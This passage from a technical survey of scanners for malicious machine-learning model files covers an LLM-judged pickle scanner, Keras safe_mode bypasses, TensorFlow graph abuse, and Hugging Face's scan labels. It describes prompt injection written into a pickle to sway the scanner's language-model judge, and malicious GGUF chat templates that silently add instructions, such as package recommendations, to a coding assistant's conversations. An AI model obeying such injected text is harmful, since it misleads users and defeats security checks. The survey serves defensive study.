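5. It outputs the kept states in their original order.

The result contains each risky operation and everything that contributed to it. On average, this cuts the record to 404 states and reduces the text by 88.9%, measured in tokens, the units of text that language models process. The longest record had about 11.1 million tokens, far too many for the judge to read at once, and shrinks to about 196,000.

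DITTO sends the remaining states to a language model judge, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It prompts the judge to treat any action other than calling functions to load the model's structure and weights as malicious. The judge describes how the file uses each risky import and labels the use benign, malicious or uncertain. It also gives an overall verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious". DITTO reports the judge's reasoning along with the states so a person can check them.

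### A YOLO model and an attack

Two files from the study show what the extra information adds: the YOLO11 model that picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged for using `getattr`, and a malicious PyTorch file from Hugging Face that uses `eval`.

| | YOLO11 | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| Import outside the allowlist | `getattr` | `eval` |
| Arguments | The part of the network that makes detections, and the name `forward` | A string of Python code |
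| Effect of the call | Retrieves the method that runs this part of the network | Runs the code |
| Verdict | Likely benign | Likely malicious |

The record given to DITTO's judge shows the import, but also that the YOLO11 file applies `getattr` to a piece of the model and that no file, network or shell operation follows. If the file had instead used `getattr` to fetch a function that runs commands, the record would have contained that function's name and any later call to it.

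In the malicious file, the emulator represented `eval` by a symbol and recorded the call to `eval` on the attacker's code without running it. The full record had 258 states. DITTO kept two, the import and the call, and the judge based its verdict on those.

The judge still has no access to the source code of the functions named in the file. It has to rely on what it learned in training about libraries such as Ultralytics, or guess what a function does from its name and arguments. A shell command among the arguments is suspicious whichever function receives it, but a gadget from an obscure library with an innocent-looking argument would be harder to recognise.

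### Accuracy and the choice of judge

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. DITTO scanned all of them and caught every malicious one. Over three runs, it wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless models, or 0.7%. Its F1 score was 0.966 out of 1, compared with 0.776 for the next-best scanner. F1 combines the share of a scanner's warnings that are correct with the share of malicious models it catches.

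The researchers also tried two other judges, and a version that gave the default judge the complete record.

| Judge | Harmless files flagged (of 959) | Malicious files missed (of 92) | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (default) | 7 | 0 | 0.966 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, complete record | 50 | 0 | 0.785 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.830 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.1 |

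With the complete record, DITTO could not finish eight files and raised about seven times as many false alarms. The backward search therefore improves accuracy as well as speed, presumably because the judge makes more mistakes when the record includes thousands of routine operations.

Changing the judge affected missed attacks more than any other change the researchers tested. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, missed 26% of the malicious files, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made no errors. Anyone who runs DITTO would need to retest it whenever the language model changes, even if the rest of the scanner stays the same.

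The malicious files GPT-4.1-nano missed were all demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. Such files are common in the benchmark. Ali and Case ran the 84 supposedly malicious files from the PickleBall study, which supplied most of DITTO's malicious set, and found that 16 only printed text. Qin and colleagues added nine files of their own that print "Yippie!". By these counts, about 25 of the benchmark's 92 malicious files only display a message.

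A file that can run a shell command to print a word could run a harmful command in the same way. DITTO's prompt told the judge to treat any such action as malicious, but GPT-4.1-nano did not follow that instruction consistently. A user may not mind a lenient verdict when the command is harmless.

The emulator and the backward search take only about 0.17 seconds per file. The language model takes up the rest of the scan time, so the total depends partly on the company that hosts it. The default setup also sends part of the file's contents to an outside service, which may make that setup unsuitable for confidential models.

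### Inconsistent verdicts

Qin and colleagues set the judge to vary its answers as little as possible but do not guarantee the same verdict every time. They examined all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In 13, the record contained too little information to show that an operation was harmless, so the judge flagged the model as a precaution. One of these models rebuilt an ordinary NumPy array with incomplete parameters.

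In the other seven, the judge's verdict contradicted its explanation. For an NVIDIA model, it described the normal reconstruction of an object that stores settings, found nothing malicious, and still returned "likely malicious". The answer format may contribute to this, because it puts the overall verdict before the explanation. A language model that fills in the fields in order would generate the verdict before writing out the reasons for it. Reversing the order would be easy to test.

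### A small set of attacks

DITTO's perfect detection rate comes from only 92 malicious files. If it missed 3.2% of malicious files in general, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.968^92) of catching all 92. The result is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

Even this estimate assumes that the 92 files are a random sample of the attacks a scanner will face. Qin and colleagues assembled the benchmark from 83 files in the PickleBall collection and nine they made themselves. All nine use `os.system`, the most recognisable function an attacker could choose. Seven of them differ only in how they package the pickle, and they test DITTO's use of the framework's loader more than its judge. The benchmark includes no systematic sample of the 133 gadgets that PickleCloak found, which would be a harder test.

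The low false-positive rate is better supported, because the harmless set is larger and more varied and the researchers checked most of it by hand. However, the same team designed the scanner, and no independent group has yet repeated the test on files it selected and labelled itself.

### Text that instructs the judge

A pickle can contain any text, and some of it may reach the judge. An attacker can therefore include instructions meant to change the verdict, a technique called prompt injection. Blocklist scanners don't have this weakness, because they never interpret the text in a file.

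Qin and colleagues tested this only in a preliminary way. They hid a call to `os.system` among more than 800 harmless states and added text that described the operations as standard PyTorch initialisation and told the judge to ignore warnings. The judge still identified the shell command and recognised the text as deceptive. But both the wording and the choice of function were obvious. Because DITTO's code is public, an attacker could run it privately and try many wordings and less familiar functions until a file passed. The researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks aimed at a particular language model might work.

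They offer the list of states as a safeguard, because a person can read it without relying on the judge. The list helps people spot false alarms, but a successful injection produces a clean verdict, and few users would study the details of a file that passed. A fixed rule could flag calls to functions such as `os.system` whatever the judge decides. It would stop the crudest attacks, but it would need its own blocklist, and blocklists usually miss some dangerous functions.

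Ali and Case gave a language model a smaller role. They had GPT-5.5 review records of the system calls, or requests to the operating system, made by 10,000 models that their dynamic scanner had already classified as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran an unexpected shell command. It also raised false alarms, and in one it confidently misidentified a repeated folder lookup as hidden imports. They reviewed its reports by hand before adding any detection rule. Because GPT-5.5 examined only files that had already passed, its mistakes could waste their time but could not clear a file that the scanner had flagged.

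## Scanning Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and GGUF files

Picklescan, Fickling and DITTO all look for pickles, but most new models on Hugging Face use other formats. Those formats restrict what a file can do, but few are completely safe. Some let a file carry code, or name code for the loader to run. Others allow only a fixed set of operations, but an attacker can misuse these, for example to read a private file and send it over the network. Even a format that holds only data is dangerous if the program reading it has a flaw, such as a missing length check.

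### Keras configurations and Lambda layers

Keras is a programming interface for building neural networks, closely tied to TensorFlow. Its recommended format, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive that keeps the weights in one file and describes the model's structure in another, `config.json`. A simplified entry for one layer looks like this:

```
{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 64}}
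```

When Keras loads the file, it finds the class `Dense`, an ordinary layer of neurons, and creates one with 64 units. Much like the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes in a pickle, text in the file determines which Python object the loader fetches and creates.

Keras files can also contain code. A developer who needs a calculation that Keras lacks can wrap a Python function in a Lambda layer. Keras saves the function as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code, and an attacker can put any code there. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) describes an early flaw, CVE-2024-3660, that let this code run when the victim loaded the model. In response, Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, a default setting that blocks the loading of bytecode from Lambda layers.

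### Bypasses of safe_mode

The setting blocked bytecode but did not restrict the names in the configuration. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) reports that an attacker could edit `config.json` to name any Python module and function, with arguments, and Keras would run the function during loading. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Keras barely checked what a name referred to and accepted an ordinary Python function in place of a layer.

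JFrog found that a Lambda layer could likewise refer to an existing function by name. `safe_mode` did not block such a layer because it contained no bytecode. The function ran during loading because Keras can call layers while it rebuilds the connections between them. The attacker had limited control over the call, since the first argument was always a tensor and the file had to supply the others by name. But Python's standard library contained a function that worked within these limits and could call a more dangerous one.

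Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, accepted functions only from Keras itself and a few related packages. This allowlist was too broad because Keras itself contains functions that attackers can misuse. JFrog pointed to one that downloads a file from the internet into a folder the caller chooses. An attacker could use it to add a login key to the victim's machine and then connect remotely. GitLab's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) notes that this bypass worked in Keras's default configuration.

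Another Keras function could switch `safe_mode` off. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) explains that a configuration could call this function early in loading and then include a Lambda layer with harmful code. NVD's *CVE-2025-9906 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the call and the layer could be in the same archive. Keras 3.11.0 fixed the flaw by requiring imported objects to belong to a type meant for saving in a model and by blocklisting several internal utilities.

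The fourth bypass needed no gadget and relied on an older format that Keras still loads. This format stores a whole model in HDF5, a general file format for numerical data. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) reports that Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` for these files without warning, so a user who set it could still run whatever code was in a Lambda layer.

Google's security team first marked this report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, the team said that it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary and that a truly safe mode "in Python for this isn't really possible". The Keras team disagreed and extended the setting to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3. That version also closed an attack route through a layer that wraps PyTorch modules, according to Averlon's *CVE-2025-49655*.

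Users appear to trust `safe_mode` more than Google does. The same researchers showed two Keras scripts that differed only in this setting to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Average comfort with loading a shared model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with `safe_mode` off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to eight. The sample was small and not representative.

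Further bypasses followed in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a Keras layer that loads a separate TensorFlow model from a path given in the file. Keras 3.13.0 loaded this second model even with `safe_mode` on, so its contents could run when the victim used the Keras model. The developers have since changed the code.

Fixes also take time to reach users. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that 2.x versions of Keras from 2023 still had many more downloads than most 3.x releases. A scanner that recognises an old attack can therefore remain useful long after Keras's developers have fixed the flaw.

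### Weights that refer to other files

An HDF5 file can reference data stored in other files. This is a legitimate feature for large scientific datasets, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) reports that Keras followed such references when loading weights. A malicious model could make Keras copy bytes into the model's tensors from any file the victim could read. `safe_mode` did not prevent this because it covers only object creation.

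This attack runs no code and sends no data by itself. The attacker benefits only if they later see the model's outputs or a newly saved copy, for instance when the victim offers the model as a public service or publishes a fine-tuned version.

The first fix did not cover a related HDF5 feature, the virtual dataset, which assembles one array from parts of other files. *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that Keras versions up to 3.13.2 still read outside files this way. Rapid7 lists 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 as fixed.

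A static scanner could catch both attacks by reporting any reference to an outside file. It wouldn't need to judge the file's purpose, since a downloaded model rarely has a good reason to read its weights from elsewhere on the user's disk. It would need to check for both HDF5 features, because the first fix covered only one.

### How scanners handle Keras files

ModelScan flags Lambda layers. ModelAudit looks for these as well as custom objects, suspicious text in the configuration, and Python files or executables packed into the archive, according to *ModelAudit Scanners*, the documentation from its maker, Promptfoo.

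*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* tested two commercial scanners on Hugging Face several weeks after the first Keras CVEs became public. All of its malicious test files opened a shell on the victim's machine, and its harmless Lambda layers did nothing.

| Keras file | Protect AI | JFrog |
|---|---|---|
| No Lambda layer, either format | No issue | No issue |
| Harmless Lambda layer, `.keras` | Suspicious | Unsafe |
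| Harmless Lambda layer, HDF5 | Suspicious | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe |
| Configuration naming a function outside Keras | Unsafe | No issue |
| Configuration misusing Keras's own functions | Suspicious | Never finished |

JFrog's scanner rated every file with an ordinary Lambda layer the same, whatever the code did. Even its report on the harmless ones referred to "malicious code". Protect AI's scanner did worse on these files, flagging both harmless layers and neither malicious one. It did catch the configuration that named an outside function, using a rule Protect AI added after the vulnerability became public.

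The test used only one file for each case, so it can't give error rates, but it shows what triggers the rules. A rule that looks for Lambda layers will flag every legitimate model that uses one and miss an attack that names a function elsewhere in the configuration. A scanner could instead compare every module and class in `config.json` with a list of Keras's standard layers. It would still flag custom layers, and the list would have to name individual classes, because the fix in Keras 3.9 showed that approving a whole package is too permissive.

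Skops, which also uses JSON, had a similar problem. Before version 0.12.0, its loader checked the names in some fields of the file but used other fields to choose what to run. A user who approved what looked like a harmless type, such as Python's integer, could therefore unknowingly run the attacker's code. ModelAudit checks for three published Skops flaws, including this one, and for the versions they affect.

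### TensorFlow SavedModel

A SavedModel is a folder containing a model's weights and a computational graph, which describes the operations that turn an input into an output. In a simple model, these operations might multiply the input by the weights and add a constant. TensorFlow runs the graph directly, so a SavedModel usually needs no Python code.

But TensorFlow has many operations besides arithmetic. Some load training data from disk, save checkpoints, print debugging information or communicate with other machines. If the graph includes one of these, TensorFlow executes it like any other operation.

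Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, called the misuse of such operations TensorAbuse. They first looked for "persistent" functions, those that TensorFlow saves as part of a model, and found 1,083 in version 2.15.0. They then used language models to classify what each function could do. From 20 of these functions they built four attacks, which *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes:

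- The file leak reads a private file, such as a login key, and sends it to the attacker.
- The IP exposure attack contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's network address.
- The code execution attack writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library, so that the attacker's code runs when a program next imports that library.
- The shell access attack adds the attacker's key to those the victim's machine accepts for remote login, and sends the attacker the victim's username.

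All four attacks run during inference, when the victim gives the model an input, so a dynamic scanner that only loads the model would detect nothing unusual. Zhu and colleagues report that Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, used a language model agent to search a later version, TensorFlow 2.18.0. The agent had tools to find functions that TensorFlow saves with a model, judge whether they could be misused, consult the official documentation and search the web. It looked for four abilities an attacker needs: reading files, writing files, sending data and receiving data.

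Some TensorFlow operations have names that make these purposes obvious, and Nabeel and Starov expect scanners to recognise them. They were more interested in operations meant for something else, such as building a table or helping with debugging, that can do the same things. They checked the agent's findings by hand because some of the examples it wrote didn't work.

They combined the operations into two sample attacks, one that stole a file and one that planted a harmful program. They found no operation that ran the planted program directly, so the second attack relied on the user's system starting it later. Both attacks use an operation that calls back into Python, a type that ModelAudit's documentation lists as a warning sign. The paper states that existing scanners miss such attacks but gives no test results for these two, so the work by Zhu and colleagues is better evidence of evasion.

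### Why alerts on TensorAbuse did not count as detections

Ali and Case ran newer scanner versions on the four TensorAbuse models. Picklescan and Fickling can't read SavedModel files. ModelScan flagged the file leak and shell access attacks because their graphs contained operations for calling another machine. ModelAudit flagged all four models, but because of operations that save and restore checkpoints.

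Ali and Case then found that each tool gave the same alerts on harmless models containing the same operations as the attacks, so they credited neither tool with detecting any of the attacks. This was clearly right for ModelAudit, because its alerts concerned saving and restoring weights, which is routine, and not the operations that did the harm.

The decision is harsher on ModelScan. Its alerts identified the network operations that the attacks used, and a user might reasonably want to know that a downloaded model can contact another computer. Ali and Case don't say how common these operations are in harmless models. If they are rare, the alert would be a useful prompt to investigate, although it still wouldn't distinguish an attack from a model that legitimately runs on several machines.

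A more precise scanner would examine operations' arguments as well as their names. According to Ali and Case, Zhu and colleagues proposed searching the graph for exploitable operations and then checking their file paths and network addresses. This would help distinguish an operation that reads a vocabulary file from the model's own folder, which is normal, from one that reads the user's login keys.

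Nabeel and Starov propose giving the graph to a language model after an ordinary scan has passed the file. The language model would identify operations that can access files or the network, look for suspicious sequences, and explain its verdict. A graph that lists a folder, reads a file from it and sends data to a server would be a strong sign of theft, even if each operation has innocent uses. They report no detection or false-alarm rates for this method. It would probably share some of DITTO's weaknesses, including inconsistent verdicts and susceptibility to text written into the file to influence the judge.

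A scanner that inspects arguments can read a file path or address stored in the graph as fixed text, but the graph can also compute one from other values while the model runs. The scanner would then have to work out the result without executing the graph, or treat any file access with an unknown path as suspicious.

Tools that observe the running model avoid this difficulty if the harmful behaviour occurs during the test. ModelShield and RE-MOAT, the detector introduced in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, both caught all four attacks during inference.

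### TFLite and ONNX

TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, has fewer operations for an attacker to misuse. Promptfoo identifies two ways around that restriction. A model can require a custom operation that the application must supply, or it can use the Flex delegate, which makes full TensorFlow operations available. A scanner can detect either requirement in the file. If the model uses Flex, the scanner needs to check for the same harmful combinations as in a SavedModel.

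ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also describes a graph, but from a limited set of predefined mathematical operators. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* notes that scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models. However, ONNX is less flexible, since many scikit-learn models have no ONNX equivalent and the format suits inference better than further training.

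ONNX models can use custom operators too. The file contains only the operator's name and settings, while the code that performs it comes from an outside library that the user has to install and register. An attacker therefore has to persuade the victim to accept both the model and the library. A static scanner can tell from the ONNX file that a model needs a custom operator, but judging what the operator does requires inspecting the library separately.

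Large ONNX models often keep their weights in separate files, and the main file gives the path to each. Each path should lead to a file in the model's folder. If the program reading the model doesn't enforce this, an attacker can use a path to a private file outside the folder. The program would then load that file's contents as weights, with much the same result as the HDF5 attacks on Keras.

This is one of the easier attacks to detect statically, because the scanner can work out where each path leads and reject any that leaves the folder, without needing a list of dangerous functions. Promptfoo lists this check for ONNX, along with checks that tensor sizes match the amount of data in the file.

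Those size checks guard against flaws in the program that reads the file. If a file declares a tensor of 1,000 numbers but supplies only 10, the program should stop with an error, but one that doesn't check the size may read past the end of the data into unrelated memory. A search for suspicious names would miss this because nothing in the file looks like code.

### GGUF and chat templates

GGUF, the data-only format for language models, holds weights and metadata. A header at the start of the file gives the number of tensors, their dimensions and the positions of their data. The program loading the file uses these figures to decide how much memory to reserve.

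An attacker can choose dimensions so large that their product exceeds the biggest number the program can store, and the result may wrap around to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it, which can crash the program or, in some cases, let the attacker run code. Programs that read GGUF files are often written in C or C++, which do not prevent such errors automatically.

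ModelAudit checks the header, the tensors' dimensions and types, and the alignment of their data. It also limits resource use. These checks can stop many malformed files before they reach a vulnerable reader, but fixing the vulnerability itself means updating the reader. A scanner can test only for conditions its developers thought of, and its own parser may have flaws.

GGUF metadata can also contain a small program, the chat template. A language model receives a conversation as one piece of text, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. The template describes how to assemble that text. Developers usually write it in Jinja2, a template language with conditions and loops, and the software runs the template whenever it prepares a conversation for the model.

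Jinja2 can reach Python objects through the values it handles, so a template can reach functions that run commands unless the software restricts this access. This caused the vulnerability CVE-2024-34359. According to Promptfoo, it affected llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python, when the library loaded a malicious chat template. The library's developers fixed it by running templates in Jinja2's sandbox, which blocks access to the dangerous parts of Python. The attack could work even if the model's weights were harmless, so a "data-only" format offers little protection once software interprets its metadata.

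A template can cause harm even without escaping the sandbox. It normally determines what text the model receives, so an attacker could use it to add hidden instructions to every conversation, or only to those that mention a certain subject. For example, the attacker could instruct a coding assistant to recommend a particular package. The user would see their own question and the model's answer, but not the added text.

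ModelAudit's template checks look for code execution, dangerous functions and access to sensitive data. Hidden instructions in plain English don't have to contain any of these. A scanner could search for unusual sentences or conditions, but legitimate templates also contain instructions, such as a default description of the assistant's role. Comparing the template with the original developer's version would be more reliable, since many GGUF files are conversions of models that someone else published. This comparison would not help if the original developer were the attacker.

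### Code shipped beside the weights

A repository can offer its weights in SafeTensors and still require the user to run untrusted code. New types of model often need Python files that the user's software does not yet include. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download and run them from the repository if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. A scan of the weights does not cover these files.

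*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* explains that PyTorch Hub's loading function is designed to download a repository from GitHub and run the repository's code to create the model. PyTorch Hub does no automated scanning and accepts any public repository, including ones that PyTorch's developers have not reviewed.

This code is easier to scan than pickle in one way, because the attacker's functions are in the repository as readable source. Scanners can use the same methods as for other software packages, such as the taint analysis in MalHug, which also examined dataset-loading scripts. But Python source can contain branches and loops and can download more code when it runs, so although avoiding pickle makes the weights safer, it doesn't necessarily make the whole model easier to check.

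### Which dangers suit static scanning

Static scanning works best for code in a known place. A scanner can reliably report that a Keras file has a Lambda layer or that an ONNX model needs a custom operator. It is much less reliable at distinguishing harmful code from harmless code, as the tests on harmless Lambda layers showed. An organisation can avoid that judgement by refusing all such code, but it will also reject some legitimate models.

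Harmful uses of legitimate operations are harder to detect. The scanner has to analyze how the operations work together, and important arguments may not exist until the model runs. Static analysis can narrow the search by identifying models that can access files or the network, which a dynamic scanner or a person can then examine.

The usefulness of static checks varies more for flaws in the software that reads model files. The checks work well for simple rules about paths, sizes and positions, because the scanner can test these exactly without guessing anyone's intentions. They offer little protection against an unknown bug triggered by a file that obeys all the published rules.

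The table shows what the scanners' documentation covers for each format. It describes the checks they attempt, not how well those checks work.

| Format | picklescan | Fickling | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keras `.keras` | No | No | Lambda layers | Lambda layers, custom objects, suspicious configuration text, embedded files |
| Keras HDF5 | No | No | Lambda layers | Lambda layers, custom layers, suspicious configuration text |
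| TensorFlow SavedModel | No | No | Operations on a blocklist | File access, Python calls, operations that run code |
| TFLite | No | No | Not listed | Custom operations, Flex delegate, metadata, damaged data |
| ONNX | No | No | Not listed | Custom operators, outside file paths, tensor and file sizes |
| GGUF | No | No | Not listed | Header, metadata, tensor layout, resource limits, chat templates |
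| SafeTensors | No | No | Not listed | Header, metadata, tensor sizes and positions |

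## Scanning on model hubs and the warnings users see

Most organisations download models from public hubs without scanning them, according to Chhabria, so the hub's checks are often the only ones a file gets. Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploaded files and shows the results next to each file. These results are only warnings, and the user still decides whether to download.

### From upload to result

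Every commit to a Hugging Face repository starts a scan of the files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, results can take a few minutes to appear. If a file has no badge, its scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have failed, and the user can't tell which from the missing badge.

| Scanner | On the hub since | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | One of the original two | Looks for known malware and, since August 2025, for dangerous pickles |
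| Hugging Face's picklescan | One of the original two | Lists a pickle's imports and highlights suspicious ones |
| Protect AI's Guardian | October 2024 | Flags files that can run code, in pickle, Keras and other formats |
| JFrog | March 2025 | Extracts any code and looks for malicious use |
| VirusTotal | October 2025 | Checks the file with many antivirus engines |

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, written when the hub had only two scanners, explains that the company added the import scan because ClamAV caught many dangerous files but no pickle exploits. The page warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it can, and that users are responsible for checking files themselves.

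In August 2025, the networking company Cisco, which develops ClamAV, extended it to detect dangerous pickles in common model files and agreed to scan every public file on Hugging Face. The hub then had nearly 1.9 million models and was gaining a new one every seven seconds on average.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives the most detailed totals. By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model had its own repository, Guardian flagged something in about 3.7% of repositories.

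Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. Its figure is therefore not a count of attacks. Ali and Case used their dynamic scanner to run 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or 0.04%. The two figures cover different models and periods, but the gap is so wide that most of Guardian's flags are probably on harmless models.

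When JFrog's scanner finds code in a file, it analyses what the code does. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, this is meant to reduce false positives. DevOpsDigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025) adds that models would get a "JFrog Certified" checkmark to show which ones are safer to use.

A file's page on Hugging Face shows the result from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and links to a full public report (VirusTotal, 2025). Carreira and Quintero report in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that the scans cover more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. VirusTotal adds less for model files than its number of engines suggests. Hugging Face already ran ClamAV separately, and Cisco claimed in 2025 that ClamAV was the only antivirus engine on VirusTotal that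 could detect malicious models.

### How the results become one label

Hugging Face shows the most severe scanner result as a file's final label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* recorded these labels in its 2025 tests of Keras and other files, before the hub added VirusTotal. The table shows some of the results.

| File | picklescan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
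|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit naming an outside function | Not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, `.keras` | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious pickle with a misleading extension | Not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Skops exploits | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

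In the first row, the rule helped because one scanner's detection was enough to warn users. The second row shows the drawback, which is that a harmless file gets the worst label if any scanner wrongly flags it. Each additional scanner can therefore add false alarms as well as detections.

Hugging Face labelled the Skops exploits "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format. When it combined the scanners' results into one label, it counted Protect AI's "No issue" and JFrog's "not a model" as clean results. Hugging Face could avoid this error without improving any scanner by showing "Safe" only after a scanner that supports the format has scanned the file.

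In the third row, picklescan's result depended on the file's extension. When the researchers uploaded the same pickle under several common model extensions, picklescan flagged it as malicious.

The scanners also disagree about ordinary models. Chhabria describes a 396 MB Tagalog language model that ClamAV marked as suspicious, while VirusTotal, JFrog and Protect AI reported no issue. Chhabria's own scanner, ModelAudit, rated it critical. Chhabria counts this as a miss by the other scanners, but shows only that the file uses a risky loading function, not that it does any harm. A user who sees these conflicting results has no easy way to tell which scanner is right.

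### Downloading a flagged file

Hugging Face keeps a small test repository, *unsafe-model*, that shows what visitors see when a file is flagged. A message at the top reads "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe". The flagged file is still listed with the others, and the import that caused the alert, Python's `exec` function, appears next to it.

Hugging Face's documentation advises owners to remove a suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. Some owners would rather keep the file. In the forum thread *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether a flagged 485 MB pickle could lead to the account being closed, and was told that the label is only a warning to users and the owner. Harsh12 answered that the app, part of a university project, would stop working without the file.

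Many users never see a model's web page, because their programs typically give a library the model's name and the library downloads and loads the files. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that loading a flagged model this way produced no warning, and that even on the website, some repositories with a detected dangerous call had no banner. Protect AI published this to introduce Guardian, a product for companies, before it partnered with Hugging Face, so it had a reason to stress the gaps. But the basic point holds without Protect AI's evidence, because users who never open the page can't see a warning on it.

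Programs can retrieve the scan results. In another forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloads models from the command line wanted to see the results before downloading. The answer was to use an option in Hugging Face's Python library that returns security results with the list of files. It is off by default because it makes more work for the server.

If nobody checks, the remaining protection is on the user's machine, mainly PyTorch's `weights_only` mode for pickle files. Companies can also route downloads through a proxy, a server that fetches files for employees and can refuse some of them. Cloudsmith publishes a rule for its proxy that rejects any model Hugging Face's scan did not mark "SAFE", and JFrog sells a proxy that blocks models it considers high-risk. JFrog describes a model that looked safe to the hub's scanners but fetched a second, malicious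 model while loading. A proxy can stop such an attack because it also checks the second download.

### How common the warnings are

Qin and colleagues also counted the labels that Hugging Face's pickle scan gave to the popular pickle files in their survey of recent Hugging Face repositories. These are separate from the combined labels.

| Result of the pickle scan | Files | Share of all 9,544 | Most popular example (monthly downloads) |
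|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% | OpenAI (7.2 million) |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% | NVIDIA (1.5 million) |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% | BoltzGen (0.6 million) |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% | IBM Granite (2.6 million) |

The researchers found nothing malicious in the 21 files labeled "unsafe", the strongest label, or in the 685 without a valid result. These were all popular files, so the finding is weak evidence of how well the label works on obscure uploads. Attacks are more likely among those, because someone usually reports a malicious file before it reaches 1,000 downloads a month.

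The cautions affect far more people. About one in three files with a valid result had one. Qin and colleagues did not inspect these 2,998 files, but the files come from popular repositories, and most are probably harmless ones that import something outside Hugging Face's list of safe names. Going by the table, a company that accepts only files marked "safe" would refuse 3,704 of the 9,544 files, or 38.8%.

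A mild warning is sometimes the only sign of an attack. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples of their three ShadowPickle attacks to Hugging Face, where ClamAV, Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal flagged none of them. Hugging Face's picklescan marked two as suspicious because they imported libraries that were not on its list of safe names. The third used an approved name and passed all five scanners. Many ordinary models have similar warnings, so the two detections were useful only to someone prepared to investigate them.

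### Whether users trust or ignore the labels

When JFrog joined the hub in 2025, more than 28,000 models had the label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million monthly downloads. JFrog argues that this leads users to ignore the label altogether. It gives the example of a model whose Lambda layer started another program on the user's computer. The hub labeled this model only "suspicious", as it did thousands of harmless ones.

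The argument is plausible, but JFrog did not measure how users behave, and it was announcing a scanner that it promotes as a solution to false alarms. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* also suggests that false alarms may make warnings seem less serious, but does not test this. A hub could test it fairly easily by comparing how many visitors download a file before and after a warning appears on its page.

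The same paper's survey, which also covered Keras's `safe_mode`, measured whether people trust hubs that scan. The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional contacts and did not tell them the study was about security. Of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, 39 (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which has built-in scanners. Some of that comfort may come from the hub's reputation, and people who report feeling comfortable don't necessarily take more risks.

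The wording of a label seems to matter too. In the same survey, turning on PyTorch's `weights_only` setting raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 out of 10. This was a smaller increase than for Keras's `safe_mode`, although `weights_only` has the stronger security record. The researchers suggest that the names may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the PyTorch question told participants they would have to obtain the model's code separately, which some may have seen as a risk.

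These findings are consistent with the idea that people ignore warnings, because a user can dismiss "suspicious" for appearing so often and still rely on "Safe". If both happen, the scanners' false alarms and misses each do more harm than the error rates alone would suggest.

### Other hubs

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* compared five hubs and found documented scanning only on Hugging Face. Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded their attacks to three sites other than Hugging Face.

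| Hub | Scanning of model files |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Five scanners |
| OpenCSG | Uses a closed-source scanner, Gentel, which left the test uploads unscanned |
| ModelScope | No scanner specific to models |
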